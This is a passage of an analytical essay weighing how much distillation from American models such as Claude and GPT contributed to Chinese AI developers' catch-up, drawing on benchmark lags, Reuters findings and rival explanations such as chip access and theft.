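Volume is also a poor measure of benefit. Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues got a large improvement from 1,000 traces. Both can be right, because Muennighoff's student model had little prior training in long reasoning, while DeepSeek already had a great deal of its own reasoning data. Fine-tuning sets have typically held around a million prompts, so Alibaba would have had to discard most of its 151 million exchanges or use them for something else. Some of them may even have made its model worse, since researchers have repeatedly found that training on a new teacher's answers can degrade a student model, for reasons they don't fully understand.

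### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Lambert and beren argue that distillation is becoming less important because developers now get more of a model's final performance from reinforcement learning. In that stage a model learns mainly from its own attempts, so a rival's transcripts are of little direct use. Distilled traces can give the model a starting point, but a developer can also create one by sampling many attempts and fine-tuning on the correct ones, which takes more computing power. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without imitating any traces.

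Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American models were far ahead. A few good traces could save a follower months of early work there, though the follower would still have to do most of its post-training. He was answering Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who had written that distillation also takes place during reinforcement learning. Lambert objects that grades from another model are messy and that querying the strongest models throughout such training would cost too much.

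This argument underrates other uses of Claude. According to beren, the real bottlenecks in reinforcement learning are varied training environments that a model can't cheat and reliable programs for checking its work. Anthropic says Chinese developers used Claude for both, among other things. Alibaba allegedly used it to help develop training environments, and Zhipu to write tasks, solutions and tests. Such help puts little of Claude's own text into the finished model, so counting training tokens misses it. The value of this help is unknown, but it could grow as developers use more reinforcement learning.

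Epoch AI has come closest to an overall estimate. It considers followers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power and guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes their use of it several times as efficient. A threefold gain in efficiency would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to about 3.3-fold, a fivefold gain would reduce it to twofold, and only a tenfold gain would eliminate it.

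The evidence for "several times" is thin, as Epoch AI admits. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method, so sixfold is an upper bound on what distillation saved. OpenAI's "mini" models come fairly close to the large models it distils them from. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do considerably worse on some tests, especially those that need a lot of knowledge. OpenAI also has the large models' weights, which Alibaba and Moonshot don't have.

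### What Chinese documents reveal

For the investigation that described the Chengdu talks, Reuters also examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), they show that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

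In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems.

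These records are valuable because they come from the people doing the distilling, not the companies that accuse them. They show that the practice is common, and one of them concerns a leading developer. But the examples involve particular skills and mostly smaller models. GPT-4o was almost two years old when the February paper appeared, so the people using it can't have needed the latest American model. A company that hid its accounts from Anthropic is also unlikely to describe them in a paper, so these records can't be used to measure how much a flagship model such as Kimi K3 depends on distillation.

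Reuters also reported that two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed Washington's view that distillation is the main reason for China's progress. They saw it as one cause alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

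### How far behind the followers are

To measure the catch-up, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and checks how long ago the best closed models reached the score that open-weight models have now. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so their lag is a reasonable stand-in for China's, although some Chinese developers keep their strongest models closed.

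| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The index gap grew from about 7 to 8 points, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. The results for furniture and cyber tasks come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on the cyber tasks.

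*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) describes a tracker that uses a similar definition of lag with a different index. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The 3.4 months is the age of the score that Zhipu matched. It doesn't show how long Zhipu would need to reach 60, which is closer to what people usually mean by a lead. Because the lag is calculated from release dates, it also leaves out whatever American companies are using internally.

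Public benchmarks can also make the followers look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers know what the questions look like and can collect similar training data, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be especially prone to doing well on chosen tests and worse elsewhere. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's index, a lag of four months would be nearly eight. Private tests, however, may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the developer's own.

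The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also evaluates Chinese models. It uses a private benchmark, PortBench, and its own scoring of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Interconnects points out that these choices strongly affect CAISI's overall rating and can make Chinese models look further behind than they do on Epoch AI's index. On that index, open-weight models have stayed three to seven months behind since R1. CAISI and Epoch AI both test coding with a simple standard program, while developers train their models to work inside richer tools such as Claude Code, so neither result shows exactly how the models compare in daily use.

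Practical use suggests that the catch-up was real but came later than the benchmarks implied. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But they judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

### When the gap closed

In October, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, compared the accusations with the index. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* puts the American lead at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 points in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 5 points, 163 to 158.

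Most of the narrowing therefore took place before the campaigns that Anthropic counted, so the millions of exchanges reported in 2026 can't explain the early catch-up. Their growth may have helped bring the gap from 9 points to 5, though a great deal of other work took place at the same time. Distillation could still have contributed to the early catch-up. OpenAI and Microsoft suspected DeepSeek of large-scale extraction in the autumn of 2024, but they gave no amounts, and companies were then looking less closely.

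SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made genuine gains and that benchmarks can't separate these from the effects of distillation. Its count of at least 44.8 million exchanges comes from Anthropic's February and June disclosures, so it isn't independent evidence, and it leaves out the much larger September figures.

### Rival explanations

Followers can catch up quickly without copying any outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to it within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Their program scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90%. Once researchers know that an approach works, they can concentrate on it.

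The history of language models fits this explanation. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, and Meta was the first to do so. DeepSeek released a capable reasoning model four months after o1-preview. Customers could read GPT-4's answers in full, whereas OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. If access to outputs had set the pace, GPT-4 should have been easier to match. The more likely reason is that matching GPT-4 required an enormous pretraining run, while matching o1 required a method that worked on a base model DeepSeek already had.

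Published methods alone don't explain how followers overcome a large shortage of computing power, because the leaders can read the same papers. Skill alone doesn't explain it either, because American companies also employ excellent researchers and can run many more experiments. DeepSeek invented GRPO and a memory-saving design that others have adopted, and Toner calls Chinese scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative", but Epoch AI sees no reason to expect followers to innovate faster than leaders. Unlike published methods and skill, distillation helps followers much more than leaders, which is the best argument that it contributed substantially to the catch-up.

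Access to chips may explain why the lag has been so steady. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the ratio between American and Chinese computing power hasn't changed much, and that this has kept the capability gap fairly constant. If so, rented data centres in Southeast Asia and smuggled chips would account for much of the catch-up that American officials attribute to distillation. Distillation is also a way to get access to chips, since an API customer in effect rents the ones that run the teacher model. Lambert notes that this is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of them.

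Open-weight models also make Claude and GPT less important, because a developer that loses access to them can learn from DeepSeek's, Moonshot's or Zhipu's published models, which are now strong and easier to modify. Those models may contain something learned from American ones, so the developer may still be learning from American models indirectly. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete end to distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers. Large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have valuable data from their own products.

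Theft is the hardest cause to assess. Toner lists an intruder who took details of OpenAI's methods from its internal messages in 2023, and Linwei Ding, who was convicted in January 2026 of taking information about AI chips from Google. In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, much of it probably usable for training. Toner doesn't connect any of this material with a particular Chinese model, but a stolen training method could produce the same improvement as distillation without showing up in Anthropic's account records.

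On balance, the evidence supports Anthropic's phrase "in significant part", applied to some stages of post-training, better than it supports the agencies' word "core". Distillation probably saved followers time and computing power in training their models to code and reason. It can't have supplied the pretrained models they started from, and no published data show how many months of the catch-up it accounts for.

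### Data that would separate the causes

A controlled experiment would help most. A researcher could take one pretrained model, fine-tune one copy on Claude's answers and another on an open-weight model's answers to the same prompts, then put both through the same reinforcement learning. Suppose the model scores 40 without distillation, 60 with the open-weight teacher and 63 with Claude. Distillation from Claude would then add 23 points, but only 3 would depend on access to Claude, and those 3 are what matter for a policy of blocking access. Anthropic could publish its internal research in this form without revealing how it detects distillers. The experiment would need a student model close in size to the Chinese flagships, because results for a model with 3 billion parameters may not carry over to one with 3 trillion.

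The US Treasury secretary said the government had found watermarks in Chinese models. *Watermark Basins* (2026) develops a test for watermarks that needs only the suspected student's outputs, and checks how well the test works after the student has trained further. A positive result would show that the student had learned from the watermarked text, directly or through another model, but not how much this had improved it.

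Chinese developers have the best information on how much copying helped them. Their training records would show which examples came from American models and how test scores changed when those examples were removed. DeepSeek has reportedly estimated how far it would fall behind without distillation. That estimate would be such inside evidence if DeepSeek confirmed it and explained the calculation.

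The timing of the restrictions may also provide a test of how much distillation mattered. American companies had strengthened their safeguards by November 2026, while many overseas data centres have until February 2027 to obtain a licence for their Chinese customers. Chinese models post-trained between those dates should be affected more by the loss of distillation than by the loss of computing power. If they fall further behind, and those of companies that distilled most heavily fall furthest, distillation will look more important than it does now. The comparison will need private benchmarks and must allow for data centres that cut off Chinese customers before the deadline.
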